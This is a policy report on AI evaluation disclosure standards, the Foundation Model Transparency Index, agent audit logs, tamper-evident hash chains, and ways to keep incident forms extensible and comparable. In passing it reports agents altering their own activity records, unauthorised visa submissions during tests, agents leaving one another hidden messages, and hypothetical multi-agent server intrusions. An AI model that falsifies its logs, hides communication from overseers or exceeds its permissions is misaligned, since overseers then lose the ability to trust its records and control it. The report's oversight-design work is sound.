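The STREAM reporting standard takes the second half of the question seriously. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should disclose about any chemical or biological benchmark it uses, without prescribing which benchmarks to run. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups:

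- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test concerns, which results would rule it in or out, and a sample question.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, and who or what marked the answers.
- **Elicitation:** how the testers got the best performance out of the model, which version they used, and which safeguards were switched on.
- **Performance:** typical scores, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
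- **Baseline:** how human experts did, or another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to consider the results before release, and who disagreed.

A grader marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead.

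Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people usually graded each test separately, and then all three authors settled the differences. The companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully satisfied eight and partially satisfied another eight. None met the remaining seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would prove its conclusions wrong.

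Individual tests were documented much less fully than this combined total suggests. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report at least partially satisfied 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and the Opus report 11 of 23. All three reports used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave the uncertainty, and only the other two gave the human scores.

These grades are weak evidence of whether the companies were careless. Reed and colleagues chose the three reports because they were among the most detailed available, and all of them came out before the standard existed. The three graders had helped write STREAM, so someone less attached to its criteria might weigh the omissions differently.

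STREAM should outlast individual tests because its criteria apply to any benchmark. It would have helped with the o3 virology score, since a developer following it would have said that the test format was easier than usual and explained how that might affect the result. But McCaslin and colleagues say the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could get full marks for describing a saturated test well. The first version also leaves out red-teaming (in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour) and trials that measure how much a model helps human users. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, and plan to revise it as testing improves.

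### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The organisers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index have replaced indicators that were no longer informative. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use the index to score AI developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point for adequate disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) already mentioned saturation as a reason to change them, because most developers satisfied many of them.

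The third edition, published in December 2025, kept only 9 indicators unchanged. Wan and colleagues derived 36 from old ones by modifying, splitting or merging them, and wrote 55 new ones. They made three kinds of change that bear on stale fields:

- **Stricter wording.** A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities. It must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised late in training.
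- **A fixed meaning for vague terms.** A company can call a test reproducible only if it publishes the code and prompts.
- **New subjects.** The index now asks about data generated by AI, the protocols that agents use, and how far the training data overlaps with the tests.

Overlap between training data and test questions matters for every score in a system card, because a model may have seen the answers during training. No company disclosed this overlap adequately.

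The average score fell to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but the new indicators make it hard to tell how much companies changed. Four developers also entered the index for the first time, scoring between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74%, so the researchers had to look for more of the information themselves.

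Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. For most topics, though, the organisers had to choose between measuring useful disclosure and keeping scores comparable from year to year, and they chose the first. That seems right, because companies could score points on the old questions with empty answers, but it makes the 17-point fall, the index's most quoted figure, one of its least reliable.

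### The objection to free-form cards

If a form lists questions but doesn't specify the tests, the company being judged chooses them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object that the companies that build and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting its evaluations. They argue that people discuss these evaluations as if they were standards, although a technical standard normally comes from expert consensus, often reached through a recognised body. A company's own choice of tests can gain the authority of a standard without going through that process.

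Even a detailed system card can leave out unfavorable results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Similarly, Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements that AI has solved famous problems "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody knows how many problems the AI attempted. A system card that describes ten tests has the same weakness if the developer ran thirty but doesn't disclose that number.

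California's law offers some protection because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A court might find a summary misleading if it left out a bad result. It would be harder to show that a developer had misled anyone by choosing an easy test and describing it accurately.

If a regulator prescribed the tests instead, companies would find it much harder to hide a poor result, but they would also know what to train for. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. A law that listed required tests in July 2025 might well have included FrontierMath Tier 4.

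A less drastic remedy would be to require developers to list every test of dangerous abilities they ran on a model, including those they chose not to describe. Readers could then see what share of the tests had been described, and developers would remain free to adopt better ones. Outsiders could confirm that the list was complete only if the developer had kept a record of its test runs and let someone inspect it.

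## Audit logs and the evidence they preserve

Records of test runs and of an AI agent's actions are useful only if they exist before anyone asks to see them. Someone filling in an incident report already knows roughly what happened, but the engineers who design an audit log have to decide what to keep before they know what will go wrong or what investigators will ask.

Investigators can rarely recover records that nobody saved at the time. Amazon Web Services (2026), in slides on preparing for AI incidents, warns that evidence will not exist unless someone collected it before the incident. It says customers lack AI-specific records such as prompts and answers, the history of model versions, and traces of agents' decisions. Amazon sells log storage, so it has an interest in saying this, but Pustozerova and colleagues similarly note that the text an agent was working from may exist only for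 a moment, so an investigator cannot recover it later unless the software saved it.

According to Darinor's security blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), ordinary logs do not show what the model saw, why it chose a particular tool, or on whose authority it acted.

### Sorting events before or after recording them

Logging software can sort events into categories as it records them, or it can keep the raw records and leave the sorting to whoever reads them. Database engineers call the first approach "schema on write" and the second "schema on read".

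Suppose a shop asks agent A to update its euro prices. A calls a currency tool, which returns an exchange rate. A then instructs agent B in writing to change only the euro column of the price file, but B also changes the discounts.

Under the first design, the program picks a category for each action from a list such as "tool call", "message" and "file edit". It copies the few values the schema requires and discards the rest. The shop ends up with three short rows, each containing a time and the word "success". If the designers never thought of delegation, the handover to B appears as an ordinary message.

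Under the second design, the program saves the full request to the currency tool, the tool's full reply, A's instruction to B, all the text B was working from, and the file before and after the edit. It adds a time, a sequence number and the identity of each agent. To answer a question, an analyst writes a rule that finds the relevant records, and next year another analyst can write a different rule for the same records.

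| Question asked later | Categories only | Raw records |
|---|---|---|
| How many files did agents edit last month? | Yes, by counting rows | Yes, once someone has written a rule |
| What did A tell B to do? | No | Yes |
| Did the currency tool's reply contain malicious instructions? | No | Yes |
| What were the discounts before the edit? | No | Yes |
| Did B use the owner's permissions or its own? | Only if the schema has a field for this | Only if the program saved the identity B used |
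| Why did A delegate the work? | No | Partly, since A's written reasoning may not match how it reached the decision |
| Did B send the file elsewhere through a channel the program doesn't watch? | No | No |

Category logs are much better for routine work. A program can raise an alarm within seconds when the number of file edits jumps, and a manager can compare this month with last. But category logs fail in cases nobody foresaw. A category log of Anthropic's visa incident might have shown 20 successful form submissions and no sign that anything was wrong.

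Raw records can also be useless. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks on a certain region of a web page. The click means little unless someone can work out that the region contained an "approve" button, which may be hard if the page has since changed. Documents and databases the agent consulted can change too, so the researchers recommend saving the version number or, if there is none, the data itself. When several agents run at once on different machines, the machines' clocks may disagree, and an investigator may not be able to tell which action came first.

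One compromise is to give every log entry a few fixed fields, such as the time, the agent and the model version, and attach the raw record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitor it after it goes on sale, and supervise its operation. The EU has postponed these rules until at least December 2027.

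Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider of a hiring system and the employer using it might therefore each hold part of the evidence. The owner of an outside tool that the system called might hold another part and have no duty to keep it.

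The Act mostly describes what logs are for and leaves open which fields they must contain. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it prescribes no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation. Nobody has to amend the law when agents start doing something new, but a provider could record very little and argue that it was enough.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Here the Act sets a minimum list:

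- the start and end of each use;
- the database searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

That list would help someone the system wrongly identified. It would be much less useful to a researcher studying how often the system missed people on the watchlist, because the minimum doesn't include input data from searches that found no match.

Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker can compromise an agent gradually, for instance by planting false information in its memory, and that the first log entries may expire before anyone notices. Anthropic found the visa applications in late September 2026, and the earliest dated from May, so a six-month log would have covered them with little time to spare. Commercial providers often keep logs for less time. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default for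 API customers is 30 days, and some customers' terms require it to keep nothing.

### Standards for the contents of a log

A technical standard could supply the detail that the AI Act omits. ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. By 2025, a full draft had gone to national standards bodies for a vote and comments. It sets out common logging capabilities and an information model (the kinds of data a log holds and how they relate), for use alongside a company's risk management. European standards bodies planned to adopt the standard in support of the Act.

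Programmers have been adding fields for agents to OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to monitor ordinary software. By 2025 its draft conventions for generative AI included names for operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool, and fields for the agent's identity, the tool's name and the conversation. Each operation's record also links to the operation that started it. In the shop's case, these links would show that B's edit was part of the task the shop gave A, which can't be seen from the three separate rows.

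The conventions list standard values for the type of operation, and programmers can use a custom value when none fits. Under the conventions, software should record the text of prompts and answers only if the user turns this on, because the text may be long or sensitive. A company that keeps the default settings will therefore know that A invoked B, but not what A told B.

### When the log schema changes

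Log schemas will change as agents acquire new abilities, which raises the question of how to treat old entries. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with an Italian bank to turn the AI Act's requirements into 488 questions for companies that build hiring systems on someone else's language model (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, November 2026). One question is whether the company has a process for updating its log schema as new features or regulations emerge, and how past logs will remain consistent with the new version.

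The paper leaves each company to decide whether to reclassify old log entries when its categories change. Suppose a shop's software used to record delegation as a message and now has a separate category for it. If the shop leaves the old entries unchanged, a graph will show delegation starting from zero on the day of the update. Rewriting them would fix the graph but alter the evidence, and a later investigator could not tell whether the change was a correction or a cover-up.

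When a schema gains a new category, such as delegation between agents, it is safer to leave old entries unchanged, mark each with the schema version in force at the time, and store new labels separately. If the log kept the raw messages, an analyst can read them and label those that handed over a task. If it kept only categories, the old entries should be labeled "unknown", because "no delegation" could falsely indicate that no agent handed over a task.

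If a company deletes its logs after six months, they will contain a mix of old and new entries for only six months after a change in logging standards. Any yearly totals the company calculated from those logs will remain inconsistent for much longer.

### Making a log tamper-evident

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log since the software wrote it. Engineers can make alterations detectable with a **hash function**, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct different data that match a given fingerprint.

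In a hash chain, the program calculates each new fingerprint from the current entry and the previous fingerprint together. If H is the hash function and h₀ an agreed starting value, the shop's three entries give:

- h₁ = H(h₀, entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Suppose entry 2 contains A's instruction to B, and somebody later inserts the words "and the discounts" to make B's edit look authorised. Anyone who recalculates h₂ will find that it no longer matches. If the forger replaces h₂ as well, h₃ will no longer match, because it depends on the original h₂.

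A forger who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To prevent this, the company has to send the latest fingerprint at regular intervals to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. Once the auditor holds h₃, nobody can change, remove or reorder the first three entries without detection. Entries written since the last deposit lack this protection, so someone could delete them and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

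A hash chain doesn't show that the log was complete or accurate when it was written. If someone edits a file and the logging program doesn't record it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. If an agent writes a false account of its own action, the chain protects that account as well as it would a true one.

This matters for agents because they can often write to the computers they run on. In the Hugging Face incident, agents altered some of their own activity records. A hash chain with outside deposits could expose later changes to entries covered by a deposit, but only a separate recorder can address entries that were false from the start. Darinor recommends recording in the harness, the software that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls, and saving the records where the agent cannot rewrite them. A second record can also show that the agent's log is incomplete,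 for example if a network gateway registers a connection that is missing from the log.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Raw records take up more space than categories, but a rough estimate suggests that a large AI developer could afford to store them. An agent might take 50 steps on a task and accumulate 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), or about 400 kilobytes. Saving everything the model read at every step would take about 10 megabytes, because each step repeats most of the earlier text. Saving only the new text would take 400 kilobytes. At a million such tasks a day, six months of the smaller records would total about 72 terabytes. Storing them would cost roughly $1,500 a month at $20 per terabyte, a common price for cloud storage in recent years. This estimate leaves out images, backups and copies of files.

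Reading audit logs is harder than keeping them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because of the volume of data. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA built its August 2026 logging guidance for federal agencies around whether they can use their logs during an attack. Even complete raw records would not meet that standard without an index or search tools.

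Privacy is a stronger objection. The raw log of a hiring system contains applicants' CVs, and an assistant's log may contain medical questions or company secrets. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with keeping everything in case it proves useful. A large store of logs is also an attractive target for thieves. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone might attack a company just to trigger a mandatory report that would make confidential information public.

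Deletion can also conflict with tamper evidence, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Engineers can avoid this by storing the sensitive text separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain, which can still be verified after the company deletes the text. They should add a random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, somebody could recover a short answer such as "yes" by testing likely answers against the fingerprint.

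Trade secrets limit what gets into the log. A bank that builds a hiring system on another company's closed model can record what it sent and what came back, but it may have no access to anything in between. Punzi and colleagues point out that the bank must still show that the whole system complies with the Act. The law entitles the bank to only part of the technical documentation that regulators can see, and written agreements between the two companies are meant to cover the rest. A small customer will have little power to negotiate those agreements.

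These objections justify limits on who can read raw records and how long a company keeps them. They are weaker reasons not to create the records at all, at least when a developer is testing a powerful agent in its own laboratory, where little of the data is about members of the public.

### What developers should have to preserve

The three state AI laws don't require audit logs. US courts expect companies to preserve relevant evidence once they anticipate a lawsuit, but this doesn't help if the records expired before anyone noticed the incident. The developer's log may be the only evidence if the affected organisation didn't detect the incident. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Anthropic contacted two affected organisations after incidents during its own tests and found that neither had detected the activity.

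In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA addressed the gap with voluntary federal guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten practices, one of which is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

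Its definitions suggest what a log should contain. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. To decide whether B's change to the discounts was uninstructed, an investigator would need a log that included A's message and everything else B had read, not just categories, in case a web page or a tool's reply contained malicious instructions.

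NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that the developer discards the computers after a task. This makes it harder for agents to leave anything behind for one another, but it could also destroy the evidence unless the software first copies the log elsewhere. More detailed federal advice may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

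GovAI wants to go further and have policymakers specify which data frontier developers must preserve. A law could do this by requiring developers to keep whatever an agent received, sent or changed, along with the model version, instructions and permissions it had at the time. That wording would avoid listing particular log fields and would also cover delegation between agents and changes to an agent's memory.

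Such a law would also have to specify when the ordinary retention period stops running. Otherwise, a developer that discovers an incident in the fifth month could let the log expire in the sixth, before its staff have worked out what happened. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would have the response team secure the logs, record the model versions and restrict access before anyone settles on an explanation. Investigators who start with an explanation may keep only the records that seem relevant to it, and lose the ones they would need if it turns out to be wrong.

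## How a format can grow and stay comparable

Incident forms and log schemas will need new fields as AI agents do new things. Adding fields causes two problems. Software written for the old version of a format has to handle records in the new one, and totals from before and after the change may no longer measure the same thing. Engineers have several techniques for the first problem, and health statisticians have a good one for the second.

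### A six-field form and its second version

Suppose a state agency collects AI incident reports on a form with six fields. A later version adds a seventh field, for several agents acting together. In June, 40 agents work together to get into another company's server, and Agent 17 is the one that gets in. The developer shuts down Agent 17 but is still looking for the other 39 when it files the report.

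| Field | March report, version 1 | June report, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Form version | 1 | 2 |
| Date | 3 March | 9 June |
| Developer | Company X | Company X |
| Agent that took the action | Agent 5 | Agent 17 |
| Type of event | Unauthorised access | Unauthorised access |
| Has the developer stopped this agent? | Yes | Yes |
| Several agents acting together | No such field | Yes |

A neighbouring state receives copies of these reports, but its software was written for version 1 and closes a case when the answer about stopping the agent is "yes". How the software handles the June report depends on the rule its programmers chose for unknown fields.

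| Rule | What the old software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore unknown fields | Reads six fields and drops the seventh | Closes the case while 39 agents may still be running |
| Ignore them but keep them | Reads six fields and stores the seventh unread | Also closes the case, but newer software can find the field later |
| Refuse the record | Rejects the whole report | Misleads nobody, but staff may not hear of the incident |
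| Refuse only if the new field is marked critical | Rejects the report if the agency marked the field, and otherwise ignores the field | Depends on the mark |
| Ask a person | Shows the full report to an officer and waits | The officer sees that other agents took part |

Ignoring the new field is dangerous here because the field changes what an old answer means. Under version 1, "yes" meant the agent responsible had stopped, but in the June report it means one of 40 has. If the agency had instead added a field for the developer's cloud provider, the old software could have dropped it and everything else in the report would still have been true.

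The danger also depends on what the software is for. A program that only counts cases of unauthorised access each month could ignore the new field and still count correctly.

Old software can use the version number to detect that the format has changed, but not to determine whether the change matters for a particular report. A program that rejected every version 2 report would also reject those that answer "no" in the new field, even though it could have read them correctly.

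### Marking the additions that matter

X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to browsers, solve this by labelling each addition, called an extension. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), which describes the form of certificate used on the internet, classes every extension as critical or non-critical. Software must reject a certificate that contains a critical extension it does not recognise, but may ignore an unrecognised non-critical one (Docs.rs).

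The critical flag works less well when software recognises only part of an extension. *Lack of clarity in X.509* (2008), a mailing list message about the standard, reports that different browsers treated the same kinds of extension differently. In one of its examples, a browser recognises only some of the types of name in an extension that lists a website's alternative names. The writer thought the standard did not specify whether the browser should skip the unfamiliar names or reject the certificate. The incident form could have the same problem if a third version allowed the answer "agents from two companies", because software for version 2 would recognise the field but not the value. The agency would need to state in advance that an unknown value in a critical field counts as an unknown field.

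#### Modifier extensions in health records

FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, makes a similar distinction but gives the recipient more choices. According to *Extensibility*, by HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, anyone can add an extension to almost any part of a record. Each extension has a web address that identifies its definition and a value with a stated type, such as a date or a number. A program can therefore store the extension and pass it on without knowing what it means.

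An ordinary extension adds information, such as a patient's citizenship. A modifier extension changes the meaning of the part of the record that contains it. HL7's example is an "anti-prescription", which looks like a prescription but carries an instruction not to take the drug. If a program meets a modifier extension in data it is processing, it must do one of five things:

- recognise the extension and take account of it;
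- reject the record;
- display the record's text for people to read, without processing the data;
- ask a person to check it first;
- attach a warning to anything it produces from the record.

HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions* gives examples of what can go wrong when programmers copy health records into a research database and skip this step. An order not to give a patient oxycodone becomes an opioid prescription. A note that a relative had breast cancer becomes the patient's own diagnosis. Language software that processes "no evidence of pneumonia" in a doctor's notes may produce a pneumonia record with a modifier that negates it, and without the modifier the record shows that the patient has pneumonia. The database accepts these records without an error. The guide presents these mistakes as risks and does not estimate how often they occur.

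A modifier can also apply to only part of a record. In another of HL7's examples, a blood pressure record contains a good upper reading and an unreliable lower one. The program may keep the first and treat the second as missing. The neighbouring state's software could likewise keep the June report's date, developer and type of event but change the answer about stopping the agent to "unknown", so the case would stay open.

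HL7 advises avoiding modifier extensions where possible, because they make records harder for other systems to process. Similarly, if an agency marked every new field critical, each revision would stop all the older software from working. The agency should probably reserve the mark for fields that could reverse or seriously weaken an existing answer. It should also decide which fields get the mark, because a developer that could create its own critical fields could make its reports unreadable to everyone else's software.

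HL7 has also changed its rule for ordinary extensions, which used to recommend that programs ignore any they did not recognise. HL7's *Remove recommendation to ignore unknown extensions* replaced this with advice not to reject a record because it contains an unknown extension, and to preserve the extension if possible. Preserving the field would let the neighbouring state find every old report that involved several agents once it had updated its software, although it would not have kept the June case open.

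#### Why an incident agency should rarely refuse a report

Refusing a certificate is usually the safe choice, because the worst result is that somebody can't open a website, but refusing an incident report may leave an agency unaware of a dangerous event. California requires an alert within 24 hours in an emergency, and an automatic rejection over an unfamiliar field could waste much of that time.

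Having a person review them seems best for incident reports, at least while agencies receive dozens rather than thousands. The software would accept the report, send it to an officer and leave it out of the automatic totals until the officer had dealt with it. This takes staff time and works only if somebody clears the queue. If an agency received many more reports, it might have to process most of them with a warning attached and send only the most serious to a person.

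### Public registries of new values

A registry is a public list of the values people have added to a standard, with their definitions. It stops two people from using the same value for different things, as happened when Canon's printer software and TLS 1.3 both used the number 40. It also lets a recipient look up an unfamiliar value. If a developer wanted to report that agents had left one another secret messages, it could register a new event type with a definition, an example and a date. It could also name the nearest existing type, so that old software could count the report under that type. This rule, called anchoring, is also a defence against abuse.

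In FHIR, an extension's web address should lead to its definition, or the definition should be in a registry that recipients know about. HL7's guide to modifier extensions recommends that organisations also keep their own versioned list of the modifiers they have encountered, with instructions for handling each one, and update it whenever they start receiving data from a new source. The neighbouring state would need such a list too, because its software can't look up how "several agents acting together" affects the answer about stopping an agent unless somebody has worked that out and recorded it.

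The main weakness of registries is that they grow and rarely shrink. Under the guidelines in HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack*, the committee in charge should remove an extension only if it should never have been defined and nobody is using it. Otherwise the committee can mark it as deprecated and explain why, but it stays on the list. This protects old records, which would lose their meaning if a definition disappeared. But an AI incident registry could fill with near-duplicates such as "agent collusion", "multi-agent coordination" and "swarm behaviour", each with a few cases. Somebody would have to merge them for counting while keeping the original labels.

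### A few extension points that get regular use

Thomson and Pauly recommend that protocols have fewer, more general extension points, because specialised ones may go unused for long periods and stop working. Separate places on a form for new harms, new causes and new kinds of system would be specialised extension points. In HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages, standard features and later additions both use the same list of named header fields, so software reads the list constantly.

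An incident form could do the same by storing every answer as a name and a value. "Several agents acting together: yes" would then go into the same list as "Developer: Company X", and any program that could find the developer's name in that list could already skip other entries. An annex for "novel features" would need separate code, which programmers might not test for years.

One weakness of a general list is that software can't tell from an entry's position how important it is. Email programs can usually skip an unfamiliar header safely, but the neighbouring state can't safely skip the field for several agents. A general list therefore needs something like the critical flag as well. Thomson and Pauly also warn that regular use does not help much if the values never change. If every report for five years contained the same seven names, some programmers would probably write software that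 expected exactly seven.

### Declaring what will never change

An invariant is a part of a standard that its designers promise never to change, so that everything else may. QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, has a short official list of them. Thomson (2021), in *Version-Independent Properties of QUIC*, fixes the following for every version:

- the first bit of a packet, which shows whether it has a long or a short header;
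- the position and length of the version number in a long header;
- the position of the connection identifiers, which help packets reach the right computer;
- the format of the message in which a computer lists the versions it supports.

Two computers that share nothing else can still find out which versions they have in common, as long as the method for doing so stays fixed. Almost everything else in the format can then change, which makes new versions possible.

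Thomson concedes that middleboxes may still rely on traits of version 1 as if later versions will share them. The designers removed or disguised some of these traits, but many remain visible. The standard therefore has an appendix listing wrong assumptions people might make about QUIC. Thomson and Pauly make the related point that a list of invariants helps only if people allow everything else to change.

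For the incident form, the agency could fix the report's identification number, the form version, the filing date and the rule for marking critical fields. It could then publish its own list of assumptions that users should not make:

- that an incident involves one agent;
- that all the agents belong to one developer;
- that an incident happens on one date;
- that each incident has only one report.

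The version 1 form encouraged the first of these because it had room for only one agent. Anthropic's visa applications would not have fit the assumption about dates, because the model sent them in both May and August.

A badly chosen invariant is worse than none. If the agency promised that every report would name exactly one developer, it would have no good way to record an attack by agents from two companies. The agency should therefore choose invariants that describe the report, which it controls, rather than the incident.

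### Greasing and its limits

An extension point needs use to stay reliable, but a standard may go for years without a real addition. Greasing uses the extension point in the meantime by sending fake additions. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves a set of TLS values that will never have a meaning, including 16 for cipher suites, the encryption methods that a browser offers to a website. A browser adds one of these at random to its list. A correct server ignores the fake value and picks a real method, but a faulty server breaks at once, when its programmers can still fix it fairly easily.

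A programmer could write a special rule to skip the fake values, leaving the fault in place for real ones. Benjamin spread the fake values thinly across the available range to discourage this.

Thomson and Pauly describe several limits of greasing. It only imitates real use, so it exercises a small part of what a real extension needs. It works where one side offers a list and the other chooses from it, but not for every kind of extension point. The old TLS version field, for example, does not suit greasing of this kind. Enough participants must tolerate some failures, and somebody must notice and report them. Greasing has exposed faults in TLS, but they say nobody has proved that it works more generally.

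#### Drills for regulators

A regulator could try something similar with invented incident types, though this proposal is untested. The agency would reserve, say, 20 category codes and promise never to give them a meaning. Its staff would send test reports with these codes through developers' compliance software, the agency's own database and the program that calculates the annual totals. The system would pass if the code came out as an unknown category, and fail if any program rejected the report, changed the code to "other" or lost it.

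Each drill would need a label clear enough to stop anyone from sending out an emergency team. But that label would also let a software maker filter out the drills and pass every time. Drills run on a copy of the live system would avoid false alarms without a label in the report, but they would miss faults that exist only in the live system.

A meaningless code tests only the software. To find out whether people can handle a new kind of event, the agency would need a realistic invented incident, such as agents from two companies trading stolen passwords. It could give the same account to several officers and auditors and compare which facts they included in their summaries. If the summaries left out the trade between companies, the form or the training would need work. The exercise would take days to prepare, so the agency might run it once a year and the software tests every month.

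Real changes would be a better test than drills, which is why Thomson and Pauly prefer real use. But a real change to a category can break a series of statistics, whereas an agency can delete drill reports before it counts anything. This makes drills more attractive for reporting systems than for protocols such as TLS, which people don't use to measure whether the world is getting safer.

### The comparability ratio

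Even if every program reads the new form correctly, a count may rise or fall because the categories changed. Statisticians measure this effect by classifying the same cases twice, once under the old rules and once under the new. The comparability ratio for a category is:

**C = number of cases under the new classification ÷ number under the old one, for the same set of cases**

Suppose the agency changes its definition of "unauthorised access" to include cases where an agent used somebody's valid password without permission, and to exclude cases where an employee gave the agent the wrong permissions by mistake. The agency then codes 200 reports under both the old and new definitions.

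| | In the new category | Not in the new category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the old category | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Not in the old category | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The ratio is 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. Suppose the agency counted 160 cases last year under the old definition and 230 this year under the new one. The raw count rose by 44%, since 230 ÷ 160 = 1.44. To compare both years under the new definition, the agency multiplies last year's count by the ratio and gets 160 × 1.25 = 200. The rise from 200 to 230 is 15%. The change in definition accounts for 40 of the 70 extra cases, or about 57%.

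The 15% figure is very uncertain because the sample has only 200 reports. With the figures in the table, the usual formula for paired samples gives a 95% range for the ratio of about 1.09 to 1.44, so the real rise could be anywhere from zero to about 32%. With 2,000 double-coded reports in the same proportions, the range for the rise would narrow to about 10% to 20%.

It is simpler for an agency with only a few hundred reports to reread all of last year's reports and reclassify them under the new definition, which removes the need for a ratio. This works only if the original accounts contain the facts the new definition depends on, such as whether the password was valid, so a form with no room for narrative makes later comparison harder. Staff could recode the March report for "several agents acting together" only if the developer had described the other agents or the agency could still ask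 about them.

### What happened when the US reclassified deaths

In 1999, the US switched from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) for classifying causes of death, which increased the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) compared how the two revisions classified the same 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total.

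| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 |
| Cancer | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.0068 |
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |
| Syphilis | 33 | 21 | 0.6364 |

Influenza and pneumonia had a ratio of 0.6982. Recorded deaths fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, which would have looked like a large improvement in public health. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 64,144, so the real fall was 0.7%.

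The cause was mostly a change in the instructions to coders. A death certificate often lists several conditions, and coders must choose the one that started the chain of events leading to death. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did, so a death involving both heart disease and pneumonia became more likely to count as a heart disease death. Counts of AI incidents by cause could shift in the same way if an agency kept its list of causes but told staff to choose the developer's decision over the model's behaviour when a report mentioned both.

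State officials could apply the national ratios to their own figures. Wisconsin DHS's *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives an adjusted count of 379 septicemia deaths in the state in 1998, close to the 376 recorded in 1999. Without the adjustment, the 1998 count would have been about 317, and septicemia deaths would have seemed to rise by 19%.

#### Where the ratio can mislead

A ratio of exactly 1.00 can result from changes that cancel out, as when the classification moves 1,000 deaths into a category and another 1,000 out of it. Anderson and colleagues found that the total for cancer hardly changed, although many deaths moved in from pneumonia and others moved out.

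Ratios for rare categories are unreliable. The 95% range for syphilis was wide, from 0.40 to 0.87, because it was based on only 33 deaths under the old rules. Many types of AI incident will have fewer than 33 cases.

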